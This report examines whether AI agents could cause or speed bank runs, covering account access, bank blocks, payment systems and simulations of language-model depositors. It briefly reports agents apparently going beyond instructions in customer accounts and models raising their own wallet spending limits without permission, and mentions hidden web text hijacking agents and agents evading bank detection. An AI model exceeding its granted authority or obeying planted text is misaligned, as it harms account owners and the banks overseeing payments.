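Depositors may have taken even longer to decide. Cipriani and colleagues found that money left throughout Monday 13 March, even though depositors had had the whole weekend to think about Silicon Valley Bank's failure. If those who ran that day had decided by Sunday night, their orders should have gone through early on Monday. Some companies may have needed several people to approve a transfer, and others may have waited to see what the markets did. Agents with permission to act alone could have had their orders ready before the banks opened.

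Agents would save less time on the transfer itself, at least for large companies, which have been able to send money electronically for decades. A company also needs somewhere to send the money. On 10 March, payments from the banks with runs to the largest US banks rose more than sixfold, which may mean that the first companies to leave already had an account at a second bank. In a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that some of the money left the banking system. An agent whose owner has only one bank account would have to open another before it could withdraw anything, and that could take longer than all the other steps.

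Faster withdrawals would probably have mainly made Silicon Valley Bank fail sooner, because its losses had already used up almost all of its capital. AI agents would have been more dangerous to the banks that survived runs in March 2023. Those banks replaced the lost deposits by borrowing, and they would have had less time to arrange the loans.

Agents could also make unconnected depositors behave more like connected ones. Washington Mutual's customers had no common investor to warn them, and they took 12 business days to withdraw 10% of its deposits. If each had used an agent that watched the same news, they might have withdrawn their money at the same time without speaking to each other. But 74% of the bank's deposits were insured. If only the uninsured depositors had withdrawn everything at once, the bank would have lost 26% of its deposits, about the same share as Silicon Valley Bank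 lost on 9 March.

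## Can AI agents already move deposits out of banks?

AI agents can already move money out of some US bank accounts, but in late 2026 the largest banks are trying to stop them. The connections these banks approve mostly let software read an account but not send payments from it. Company accounts are more open, because corporate treasury software already has permission to send payments.

Suppose a family has $20,000 at the example bank and a company has $5 million. Each has told an AI agent to move its money if the bank looks unsafe, and one afternoon a rumour makes it look unsafe. Each agent has to get into the account, pass the bank's security checks and order a transfer to an account elsewhere. A payment system then has to deliver the money.

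### Getting into the account

The simplest way for an agent to get into a bank account is to use the customer's own login. The customer either types their password into the agent's app or lets the agent control a browser where they are already logged in. The agent fills in forms and clicks buttons on the bank's website as a person would, so it doesn't need the bank to cooperate.

Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) that major banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts, generally because the customer had given the agent a login. Most banks forbid this even with the customer's consent. Some agents also contacted call centres or seemed to go beyond their instructions. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley told her it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing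 Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Mills's article came out less than four weeks before Barr's speech, so his remark about unverified agents may not independently confirm her report.

JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said within one week in October that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking them. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said the bank did not want "rogue agents" and that there could be thousands of them. Bank of America intends to keep its limits while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026).

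Banks probably have another motive besides security for blocking agents. Albu notes that US lenders have also told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. Blocking agents protects customers from theft but also shields banks from competition, so it is hard to tell how long the blocks would last if agents became safer.

A second way for agents to access bank accounts is through a permissioned data connection. The customer agrees to share account data through a company such as Plaid, which links bank accounts to other apps. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, uses Plaid to read balances, transactions and investment holdings. JPMorgan told Hong that it supports this kind of sharing but blocks agents that log in with a customer's password. Most banks allow this read-only access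 or are moving towards it, and budgeting apps such as Quicken have had it for years.

Schwab similarly plans to connect AI models through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI to outside data and tools, according to Cailian Press's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). The models could look up balances and investment research but not make transfers.

With a read-only connection, the family's agent can see the $20,000 but cannot move it. It can still alert them to the rumour within minutes, so even a read-only agent could speed up a run.

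The third way an agent can get access to deposits is through a tool that the bank provides. JPMorgan is building a product called Smart Cash to move customers' idle cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. Fifth Third, a regional bank, plans to offer the same kind of cash management that AI companies offer, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Plans to Beat AI Disruptors at Their Own Game* (2026). These tools face no technical barrier, since the bank runs them. But a bank has little reason to build one that sends deposits to a competitor whenever the bank's share price falls, and it could switch the tool off.

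### The open banking rule

Open banking lets customers share their account data with other companies. The main US rule on it, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2024, required banks to share a customer's data on request and barred them from charging for it. Banks sued, and the bureau decided to rewrite the rule. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the 2024 version while it rewrites the rule.

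In August 2026, the Trump administration was still reviewing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's unreleased proposal to rewrite its open-banking rule, according to Berry (2026) in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*. The bureau was moving to lift the ban on data-access fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Experts told Berry for *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) that either the banks or the financial technology companies would probably sue, depending on how the fees worked.

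The outcome matters less for bank runs than for competition. Fees could make it expensive for an agent to check a customer's balance every few minutes, but to look for signs of trouble at a bank, an agent needs news and share prices, which it can get elsewhere. The rule also gives rights only to consumers, so it barely affects the accounts that hold most of the uninsured money.

### Passing the security checks

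A bank can block only the agents it recognises. An agent using the customer's own device, connection and password is hard for the bank to tell apart from the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, said he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that Truist's systems could tell their activity from his own. An agent running on a distant server should be easier to spot, because it logs in from an unfamiliar device. JPMorgan's statement to Hong covers only the agents that the bank detects.

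Telling an authorised agent from a fraudster is even harder. Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant told the same conference that a bank must confirm that the right human is involved, that the right agent is acting for them, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. A correct password confirms none of these, because a thief may have stolen it, and a customer who shared it to get help with a budget may not have wanted the agent to close the account.

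The transfer itself may not help the bank tell the family's agent from a thief either, since both would log in, add a new recipient and send the whole balance. Fraud controls that hold up such transfers will therefore hold up some withdrawals in a run. Banks have good reason to keep those controls strict, since US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023.

Many banks also send a one-time code to the customer's phone when a login or payment looks unusual. An agent running on that phone may be able to read the code. An agent running elsewhere has to ask the customer for it, so a transfer attempted overnight may have to wait until the customer wakes up. Companies often require two employees to approve a large payment, which also delays an agent unless the company has made it an approver or dropped the requirement.

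Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are planning a standard called Poppy for how a personal agent identifies itself to a business and gets the customer's permission. If banks adopted it, they could let in authorised agents and keep fraudsters out. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to an agent-driven run, because agents that banks now turn away could log in openly.

### Ordering the transfer

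If the family has no account at a second bank, the agent has to open one first, and banks must check the identity of every new customer. These checks may be a weaker barrier than they seem, because a customer could upload identity documents to an AI tool once and authorise it to open accounts for them, as the IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) points out. An agent that opened the second account in advance would still move the money much faster than one that started during the run.

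The family's agent could also use an account at a second bank to get around the example bank's block. Many US banks let customers pull money in from an account elsewhere. The agent could place the order at the second bank, so the example bank would receive a payment request instead of a login. The second bank's checks would still apply, and it might hold the money for several days before letting the family spend it, but the deposit would already have left the example bank.

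### How fast the payment arrives

The time between the order and the payment depends on the payment system used. The table gives each system's hours and limits at the end of 2025, though banks often set lower limits for their customers.

| Route | Time to settle | Hours | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACH | Usually 1 to 2 business days | Business days | Set by the bank |
| Same-day ACH | Hours, in three daily batches | Business days | $1 million |
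| Wire through Fedwire | Seconds to minutes | 9 p.m. the evening before to 7 p.m. Eastern time, business days | Just under $10 billion |
| Instant payment through RTP or FedNow | Seconds | Always open | $10 million |
| Stablecoin | Seconds to minutes, once the customer owns the coins | Always open | No common limit |

The runs of March 2023 barely showed up in ACH, the slow system for payroll and household transfers. If the family's agent uses ACH, the money cannot leave the bank in minutes, however quickly the agent places the order.

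Wires are fast enough for Barr's scenario and can carry as much money as any company needs to move, but they stop at night and at weekends. If the rumour breaks at 8 p.m. on a Friday, Fedwire has closed and won't reopen until 9 p.m. on Sunday. Until then, an instant payment is the only direct way to move the $5 million to another bank.

RTP, a network owned by a group of large banks, and the Fed's FedNow carry instant payments at any hour. RTP raised its limit from $1 million to $10 million in February 2025, and FedNow did the same that November. So the company could send its whole balance in one payment on Friday night, if its bank lets customers send that much. Many banks receive instant payments but don't let customers send them.

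At $10 million each, the present limit, 1,500 instant payments would drain the example bank's $15 billion of reserves, and 4,500 would drain $45 billion, at which point the bank would have to start selling loans. The average withdrawal in the run on Signature Bank was $11.6 million, so most of that money could now leave on a Saturday if customers split the largest payments. So far, the higher limits have done more than AI agents to make a weekend run possible.

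Stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. People can send them to each other at any time without using a bank. But a depositor first has to buy them with dollars that leave the bank by ACH, wire or instant payment. Stablecoins therefore give an AI agent another place to put the money but don't speed up the withdrawal.

Agents face fewer obstacles once the money is in a crypto wallet, because no bank has to approve each payment. An agent may also find it easier to evade a wallet's spending limits. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on wallets from the stablecoin company Circle without human permission. He does not say how anyone tested this, and the result does not show that a model could raise a limit that a bank enforces on its own computers.

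### How many people use agents with access to money

Consumer agents have quickly become popular, but few seem able to empty a savings account. Muse overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in the United States within weeks of its launch, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). It can pay for things through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Mastercard's Agent Pay also lets approved agents make card transactions. These purchases take money out of a bank, but only as much as each item costs.

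The broker Robinhood introduced AI trading accounts and a credit card for agents in May 2026. Customers put money for the agent in a separate account, so it cannot reach the rest of their savings. They also set spending limits and can shut the agent off with one tap. Scalable Capital, a German bank, is stricter. It opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but customers had to approve each trade and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

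There is little survey evidence on whether consumers use AI agents to transfer deposits. PYMNTS found that 37% of AI "power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing finances and banking. Power users are not typical consumers, and many of them may only be asking a chatbot about their budget. PYMNTS also found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. If they also want to approve transfers from their savings, most consumer agents won't be the kind Barr described, which move funds autonomously.

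The best direct count comes from Schwab, which blocks Muse dozens of times a week. That is very few attempts for a firm that held $13.3 trillion of customer assets at the end of September, even if it misses most of them. This suggests that far fewer agents have access to family savings than the 2.25 million that could force the example bank to sell loans, although Muse had been available for only about a month.

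### Company accounts

The company with $5 million may not need to share a password. According to Ward, corporate treasury systems, the software companies use to manage their cash, already have limited authority to move money through direct connections to banks. The bank knows which system is connected, has agreed to what it may do and keeps a record of its payments, which deals with most of the identity problem. The banks' announcements in October were about outside agents using customers' logins, not these direct connections.

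Most software of this kind can follow fixed rules, such as moving everything above $1 million to another account each evening. A company could let an AI model make that decision instead and leave the connection to the bank unchanged. Fintech Takes predicted in 2025 that firms might have AI pay their invoices and manage their cash flow, with people stepping in only when necessary. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* warns that a treasury system or agent set up to respond to risk alerts might move deposits before anyone checks whether an alert is true.

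A fixed rule could also respond to a false alert, so that scenario doesn't require an AI model. The most important missing number is how many companies have let a model move their cash. Ward described the permissions but did not say how many companies use them for AI, and the consumer surveys don't cover company treasuries.

Existing controls would also limit how much an agent could move. Software that has permission to pay suppliers up to $100,000 at a time cannot send $5 million to a new account. But if the company had approved its second bank as a destination and allowed large transfers to it, the agent could move the full amount within minutes during Fedwire's opening hours. Ward expects consumer agents to need the same kind of permissions and bank-set limits.

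### The case that such runs are unlikely soon

Crosman argued in American Banker on 1 October that technical hurdles and depositor inertia stand in the way of an agent sweeping up consumers' deposits. The largest banks have since made the technical hurdles higher. The family's agent now has to avoid detection and needs a second account, and it may also need a code from the family's phone. The money stays in the bank if any of these steps fails, and even if they all succeed, the payment may take until the next business day.

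The evidence for inertia is also strong. Customers of JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Bank of America keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, according to a Financial Times figure cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). People need some of that money for bills, but many could have moved part of it years ago. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, dismissed worries about agents in October, saying that products with higher rates have long existed and that customers can already switch to them easily online. Software that makes transfers easier may not change much if effort was never what held customers back.

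Others think agents will overcome inertia. Mukherjee (2026) argues in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* that lenders can no longer profit from it. In a September note, *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, the investment firm Apollo suggested that Muse and similar assistants could soon move household cash automatically. Vigna (2026) takes a middle position in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, responding that Apollo's suggestion might be premature, but not by much. All of them were discussing customers in search of better interest rates, but a customer who has ignored a better rate for ten years might still act on a report that the bank is about to fail.

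The sceptics' argument is also about consumers, but a few large depositors can cause a run. If 35 customers each had as much on deposit as one of Silicon Valley Bank's ten biggest depositors, they could withdraw $45 billion from the example bank.

The hurdles in Crosman's article are least likely to hold back customers that large. They can send wires, they probably have accounts at several banks, and they have staff who manage their cash. They are also less prone to inertia because almost their whole balance is uninsured. But these customers already moved their money quickly in 2023 without AI agents, and how much time an agent would save them depends on whether their finance directors would let software move a billion dollars without their approval.

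## Would AI agents all withdraw at the same time?

Fast transfers cause a run only if many depositors make them at the same time. If AI agents moved depositors' money out of the example bank in seconds but on different days, the bank could replace the deposits as they left.

Agents might act together because they use similar AI models and read the same data, because their owners gave them similar instructions, or because they react to one another's withdrawals. Researchers have tested parts of this in simulations. Identical copies of a language model made different choices when a run was possible but not inevitable. In a game with repeated rounds, most of the simulated banks still failed.

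### Similar models reading the same data

People react to the same bad news about a bank at different speeds and in different ways, because they read different newspapers, trust different friends and know different amounts about banking. Agents built on the same model would lack much of that variety. If the model treats a 15% fall in the bank's share price as a sign of danger when acting for one customer, it will probably do so for many others within the same few minutes.

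Official bodies worry that AI systems across finance could act alike. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, listed "model uniformity" among five features of AI that could amplify a crisis. Three suppliers provide 44% of the outside AI models that UK financial firms use, up from 18% in 2022. But that figure covers only models used by firms, and there seems to be no comparable figure for depositors' agents.

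There is some evidence that a single model's choices vary less than those of a group of people. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, play a bank-run game that people had already played in a laboratory. Like the people, the model shifted towards the safer bank as the risky one became more fragile, but its choices varied less than theirs. This was a single comparison with an old model.

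### The "Ex Machina" experiment

A more demanding test is whether copies of one model agree when the right choice depends on what the others do. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues replaced the investors in a simple mutual fund with AI. Fifty investors hold one share each. Thirty choose whether to redeem now or stay, and the other 20 always stay.

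Anyone who redeems gets $1. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets for every $1 it pays out, so each redemption costs the people who stay. Someone who stays receives:

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

Here W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ is the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody redeems, $1.00 if 20 others redeem and $0.79 if all 29 others redeem. Whatever the others do, an investor does better to redeem when θ is below 0.5 and to stay when it is above 0.77. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, as at the example bank.

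The experiment compared two kinds of AI, one of which used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program starts with no information about the payoffs and keeps a running score for each action. It usually picks the action with the higher score but sometimes picks at random, making random choices less often as training goes on. Anand and colleagues trained the programs for 500,000 rounds and repeated the whole training 25 times.

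The language model was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had no practice rounds before it read a description of the game, reasoned in writing and answered "redeem" or "stay". Each of the 30 investors was a separate request to the same model, with the same text and the randomness setting at zero.

| Condition | Q-learning programs | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | All redeem below about 0.56, all stay above it | All redeem below 0.5, all stay above 0.77, split in between |
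| Everyone knows θ, but the fund may pay nothing | All redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without this risk |
| Each investor has a private estimate of θ, accurate to within 0.01 | Switch near 0.57, as theory predicts | Switch near 0.57, as theory predicts |
| Each investor has a private estimate of θ, accurate to within 0.05 | Redeem more than theory predicts | Close to theory |

In the second condition, the investment succeeds with probability θ and doubles the fund's money. Otherwise, investors who stayed get nothing. The average return is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average return should make the same choice.

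The copies of the language model split in the middle range because they made different predictions about the other investors. Their reasoning texts almost always gave the correct number of redemptions at which staying stops paying, such as 20 at θ = 0.6. Some copies stayed because they expected everyone to settle on the outcome that was best for all. Others redeemed because they expected investors to play safe, treated both choices as equally likely, or guarded against the worst case. Nothing in the prompt favoured one prediction over another, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the answer.

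So agents using the same model may not all make the same decision. But if agents controlled every deposit at the example bank and only half of them withdrew, the $50 billion outflow would still wipe out its cushion.

### The hot stove effect

The Q-learning programs redeemed too often because of the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

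Suppose θ = 0.8 and the fund may pay nothing. If all 29 other investors redeem, someone who stays gets $1.31 four times in five and nothing the fifth time, an average of about $1.05, while redeeming pays a certain $1. Suppose a program's score for staying has settled at 1.05. After each round in which it stays, the program multiplies the old score by 0.9 and adds a tenth of the new payoff, so one default lowers the score to 0.94. Redeeming now has the higher score, so the program redeems even though staying pays more on average. After that, it stays only on the rare occasions when it still picks at random, so it gets few of the good payoffs that would correct the score.

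If nobody else redeems, staying pays $1.60 on average, and it takes five defaults in a row to bring the score from 1.60 to below 1. The chance of that is about one in 3,000 in any five rounds, but the programs play hundreds of thousands of rounds. Each program that switches to redeeming also lowers the payoff for those still staying, so a shorter run of defaults can make the next one switch. With a lower learning rate, the same drift towards redeeming took longer to appear.

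The size of the possible loss strongly affected when the programs redeemed. When Anand and colleagues had the failed fund pay back $0.75 instead of nothing, while keeping the average return the same, the point at which the programs stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. The programs no longer redeemed when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. Creditors have usually recovered much of their money in bank failures, so a total loss is harsher than most.

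This result is the most alarming in the paper but the least relevant to the agents Barr described. Trial-and-error learning is common in algorithmic trading, as Anand and colleagues note in their May 2026 summary, while assistants that act on typed instructions use language models. A company could train cash-management software by trial and error, but the software would have to practise on simulated bank failures, and what it learned would depend on how severe its designers made them.

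### Why private information made the language models act alike

Copies of the language model behaved more consistently when each was given slightly different information. The explanation comes from Goldstein and Pauzner's *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005), which analyses a bank-run game in which depositors cannot observe the bank's condition exactly.

If everyone can see that θ is 0.6, a run is possible but so is no run, and an investor can't tell which will happen. Now suppose each investor has only a private estimate of θ that could be wrong by up to 0.05. An investor whose estimate is 0.49 should redeem, because staying loses money on average even if nobody else leaves. An investor at 0.51 would gain slightly if everyone stayed, but about 12 of the other 29 probably have estimates below 0.5 and will redeem, so this investor should redeem too. That makes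 redeeming the better choice at 0.52, and the same argument continues upwards. A similar argument works downwards from investors whose estimates are so high that they stay whatever the others do.

The two chains meet at a single threshold. An investor whose estimate is exactly at that threshold can't tell whether most of the others have higher or lower estimates, so every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely. On average across those cases, the fund keeps about 87% of its value for each person who stays. Staying therefore breaks even when 0.874 × 2θ = 1, which gives θ ≈ 0.57.

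The language model's written reasoning followed this logic. In one round at θ = 0.55, with estimates accurate to within 0.05, all 30 copies predicted that each of the others would redeem if its estimate fell below some cutoff. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, because their estimates differed. The theory predicts an average of 21 or 22 redemptions at that point, so the match was rough, but Anand and colleagues found a close fit over the whole range.

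They suggest that private information could remedy the models' unpredictability, but it is not clear that it would also prevent runs. With very accurate private estimates, nearly all investors redeemed just below the threshold and nearly all stayed just above it. A bank whose condition slipped slightly below that threshold could lose almost all its agent-managed deposits at once. Between 0.5 and 0.57, those redemptions would also leave everyone with less than they would have earned if everyone had stayed.

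### From a mutual fund to a bank

Anand and colleagues argue that their results extend to bank runs, because in both cases people must judge an institution's health and guess what others will do. The argument is convincing for the basic dilemma but less so for their numerical results.

A fund investor in the game can double their money, while a depositor can only get back the deposit plus interest. At θ = 0.8 with the risk of default, staying is the right choice in the game despite a one-in-five chance of getting nothing. A company with $4.75 million in uninsured deposits should leave a bank with those odds. The Q-learning programs therefore withdrew from a fund that was a good investment but would not have been a safe place to keep money for wages.

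The fund in the main game can also always pay all 30 investors who might redeem, so nobody has to hurry to be first in line. When Anand and colleagues changed the game for the Q-learning programs so that late redeemers could get nothing, the programs redeemed up to θ ≈ 0.95 instead of 0.85. The researchers did not run the same test on the language model. A customer's place in line matters more at a bank, which could make cautious copies of a language model withdraw more often too.

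Deposit insurance makes simultaneous withdrawals less likely, but the game doesn't include it. The game is therefore a poor guide to how agents would handle insured deposits, such as a family's $20,000. It also uses copies of a single language model from 2025, and each copy makes one decision without seeing the others' choices. Real agents would reconsider every few minutes and could see signs that other customers were withdrawing.

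### Similar instructions from customers

Agents built on different models could still act at the same time if their owners gave them the same instruction. Fintech Takes imagined a repeat of the Silicon Valley Bank run in which a large share of uninsured depositors had told agents to minimise the risk of loss, instead of hearing from their investors.

An agent told only to minimise losses has little room for judgement. Suppose a company has $4.75 million in uninsured deposits at a bank with a 1% chance of failing, and that depositors of a failed bank recover 75%. The expected loss is about $11,900. A finance director might accept that to keep a good relationship with a bank that lends to the company, but the agent would give the relationship no weight. It would probably move the money as soon as it found a safer account, and so would every other agent with the same instruction, whichever company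 made the model.

More detailed instructions would spread withdrawals out. One company might tell its agent to withdraw after a 10% fall in the bank's share price and another after a 30% fall, so the bank would have time between the two withdrawals. But if the first withdrawals pushed the share price down further, they could set off the second.

Small changes in wording also affect what language models do. In *Ex Machina*, the model redeemed less often when Anand and colleagues removed any mention of a fund and described the same payoffs as "Action A" and "Action B". They suspect that training on human feedback makes models cautious about money. If so, customers' instructions, which are likely to mention savings and safety, could make agents quicker to withdraw. There is no good evidence yet on what customers tell their agents to do.

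### Agents reacting to each other's withdrawals

Withdrawals can also spread from one agent to the next. An agent cannot normally see other customers' accounts, so it would have to infer their withdrawals from the bank's share price, news reports, social media or delayed payments.

Rajan and Ruaño simulated this process with versions of Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors. GPT-4.1 mini decided for each depositor whether to withdraw and could write a short post. In the next round, connected depositors read the post and everyone saw how much had left their bank. In the full run with the language model, Silicon Valley Bank failed after 30% of its depositors withdrew. First Republic started in better condition but failed next, after 40% withdrew. The regional bank survived.

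Uninsured depositors withdrew at a rate of 81.3%, and insured depositors at 34.5%. These rates cannot be the shares of depositors who got their money out, since both are higher than the total at Silicon Valley Bank. They may include requests that the simulated bank did not process, because it paid out at most 10% of deposits per round. Theory predicts that uninsured depositors will withdraw more often, but it is odd that insured depositors, who had nothing to lose, withdrew as often as they did.

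Rajan and Ruaño then varied the links between the banks, simulating each setting 20 times. First Republic never failed when they removed all the links. It failed in 20% of simulations when the banks shared some customers, in 65% when those customers also had social connections within each bank, and in 85% when news about Silicon Valley Bank could also spread. The simulation supports the idea that links multiply each other's effects. It is weaker as a forecast because Rajan and Ruaño scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline and tuned the model to the events of 2023. They also used the language model to simulate human depositors, not the AI agents that customers might use.

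*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested AI depositors directly, and its results look much worse than those of *Ex Machina*. In the test, fifteen copies of a model have money in one bank for up to 12 rounds. A copy that withdraws gets $1 per dollar deposited, and one that stays to the end gets $1.114 if the bank survives. There is no bad news about the bank, but it holds little cash and sells long-term assets at 85% of their stated value to meet withdrawals. By these figures, it stays solvent until about 57% of its deposits have left.

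Fu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of seven models available in September 2026. The bank failed in 77% of the runs.

| Model playing all 15 depositors | Runs in which the bank survived |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 |

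The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues chose a bank that could survive or fail depending on its depositors, which corresponds to the middle range in *Ex Machina*, where the language model also redeemed some of the time. But the fund investors in *Ex Machina* chose only once, while the bank's depositors saw after each round how much money had been withdrawn, so a few cautious withdrawals in one round became bad news for depositors in the next.

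The choice of model may explain some of the rest. *Ex Machina* used a DeepSeek model, and a later DeepSeek model was the only one of the seven whose bank always survived. If the other companies' models are more prone to withdraw, *Ex Machina* may have understated how readily language models do so. Because the models differ so much, the risk to a real bank could also depend on which agent is popular with its customers. Fu and colleagues did not mix models within a simulation, so it is unclear whether a mix would reduce the risk.

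The experiment's design probably exaggerates the danger. Each copy reported a probability of withdrawing, and the computer then drew its action at random. A copy that reported only 10% every round would have a 72% chance of leaving within 12 rounds, so mild caution could be enough to bring down the bank. The prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk" and an up-to-date balance sheet that no real bank publishes. But the result was not very sensitive to the bank's finances. With more cash and better returns, the bank survived only 3 of 20 runs with four of the models, compared with 1 of 20 before.

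### False information as a trigger

False news could also set off the agents. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) listed misinformation and malicious use among the ways AI could undermine financial stability. PYMNTS describes a run that could start when criminals take over the accounts of a visible group of customers, or when customers see false balances or find their payments blocked. Other customers, and software that watches for risk alerts, then move deposits elsewhere.

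A forger could also target the agents themselves. Suppose someone publishes a fake letter in which a regulator says the example bank is running out of cash. People may differ in whether they believe it, but a forgery that fools one copy of a model has a good chance of fooling the others. If those agents withdraw $20 billion, the bank uses up its $15 billion of reserves and starts selling bonds. Agents that recognized the letter as fake now have real evidence of a run, and withdrawing may be the better choice for them too. An attacker might also hide text on a web page that an agent mistakes for its owner's instructions, a known weakness of language models.

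Information can also influence a model's choice without changing its assessment of the facts. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky investment. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the odds, which stayed close to correct. Zheng did not test bank deposits, but if the effect carries over, alarming material around a story could make an agent withdraw even when its estimate of the bank's health is accurate.

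### Could agents calm a run?

Agents might also make some runs less likely. A person who sees a frightening post about their bank may not know how to check it. An agent could compare the post with the bank's accounts, official announcements and other reports within seconds, and leave the money where it is.

The best evidence on this question comes from a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat classic experiments on herding, in which investors have private information about an asset but can also follow the crowd. The models relied mainly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles, but they could induce the models to herd by changing the set-up.

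Investors who herd into an overpriced asset are usually making a mistake that better reasoning can correct, but depositors who join a run may not be making one. Even a false rumour is a reason to withdraw if other depositors act on it.

Good analysis helps most when a bank is strong enough to survive even if every depositor withdraws. In *Ex Machina*, no copy of the language model redeemed when the fund was that strong. Few banks are that strong. An accurate agent would find that the example bank is sound but that a run could still destroy it.

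Benzinga (2026) reports that New York Fed researchers studied more than 3,000 US bank runs between 1863 and 1934 and found that the runs did economic damage mainly when banks were already weak. If agents are better than people at telling weak banks from strong ones, they might make more of their withdrawals from banks that would have failed anyway. But faster withdrawals would leave sound banks less time to arrange the loans that saved many of them in the past.

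Banks might also be able to persuade agents to stay. Before *Ex Machina*, Kazinnik used language models to simulate depositors in *Bank Run, Interrupted*. She gave the models demographic profiles, showed them a viral panic post and varied the bank's reply. Direct, personal messages with strong reassurances substantially reduced the simulated customers' intention to withdraw. The models represented people, so agents working for customers might not respond the same way. If a bank's messages can easily sway agents, forged messages might also cause them to withdraw.

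In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, binding promises between agents worked better than calm reasoning alone. When depositors could form a coalition whose members agreed not to withdraw without notice, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. The promises worked best before withdrawals had built up, because other depositors could see how much money was committed to stay. With Claude Sonnet 5, the number of surviving banks rose from zero to five out of five, but with GPT-5.6 Terra, the bank still failed every time. The simulation enforced the promises automatically, whereas a real bank would need its depositors to sign up in advance and give up some of their right to withdraw on demand.

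## What happens if agents move deposits for higher interest?

An agent can also take money out of a healthy bank just because another account pays more interest. Barr mentioned this difference in yield. These withdrawals are not a run, but they reduce the bank's profits, which can give uninsured depositors a reason to run later.

### What inert deposits are worth

Suppose the example bank pays 1% on its deposits when the market rate is 4%. Borrowing the same $100 billion at that rate would cost it $3 billion more a year. The bank saves that money because many customers never compare rates, or don't think switching is worth the effort.

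An agent removes most of that effort. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes a customer asking an agent to keep $1,000 in a checking account and move the rest to a high-yield savings account. If agents bring a quarter of the example bank's deposits up to the market rate, the bank pays an extra $0.75 billion a year. Over four years, that is $3 billion, the amount by which its assets now exceed its deposits. The bank would still save $2.25 billion a year on its other deposits, so it might not use up this cushion, but it would have less income to cover bad loans.

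The gap of three percentage points is wider than most banks earn. US banks paid an average of 2.5% on interest-bearing deposits in the first half of 2025, according to Deloitte's *2026 banking and capital markets outlook*. The Fed's main rate was then a little over 4%. Banks keep the whole 4% on accounts that pay no interest.

Economists call the value of these cheap deposits the deposit franchise. Drechsler, Savov and colleagues (2025), in *Deposit Franchise Runs*, calculate it as:

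DF = D × ((1 − β)r − c) / (r + δ)

Here D is deposits, r is the market interest rate, β is the share of that rate the bank pays to depositors, c is the yearly cost of servicing a dollar of deposits, and δ is the share of deposits that customers withdraw each year in normal times. With the paper's figures of 1.2% for c and 10% for δ, the example bank's franchise is worth $12.9 billion. If agents get the market rate on a quarter of the deposits, that value falls to $7.5 billion. It would fall by the same amount if agents didn't change the rates but doubled yearly withdrawals to 20% of deposits.

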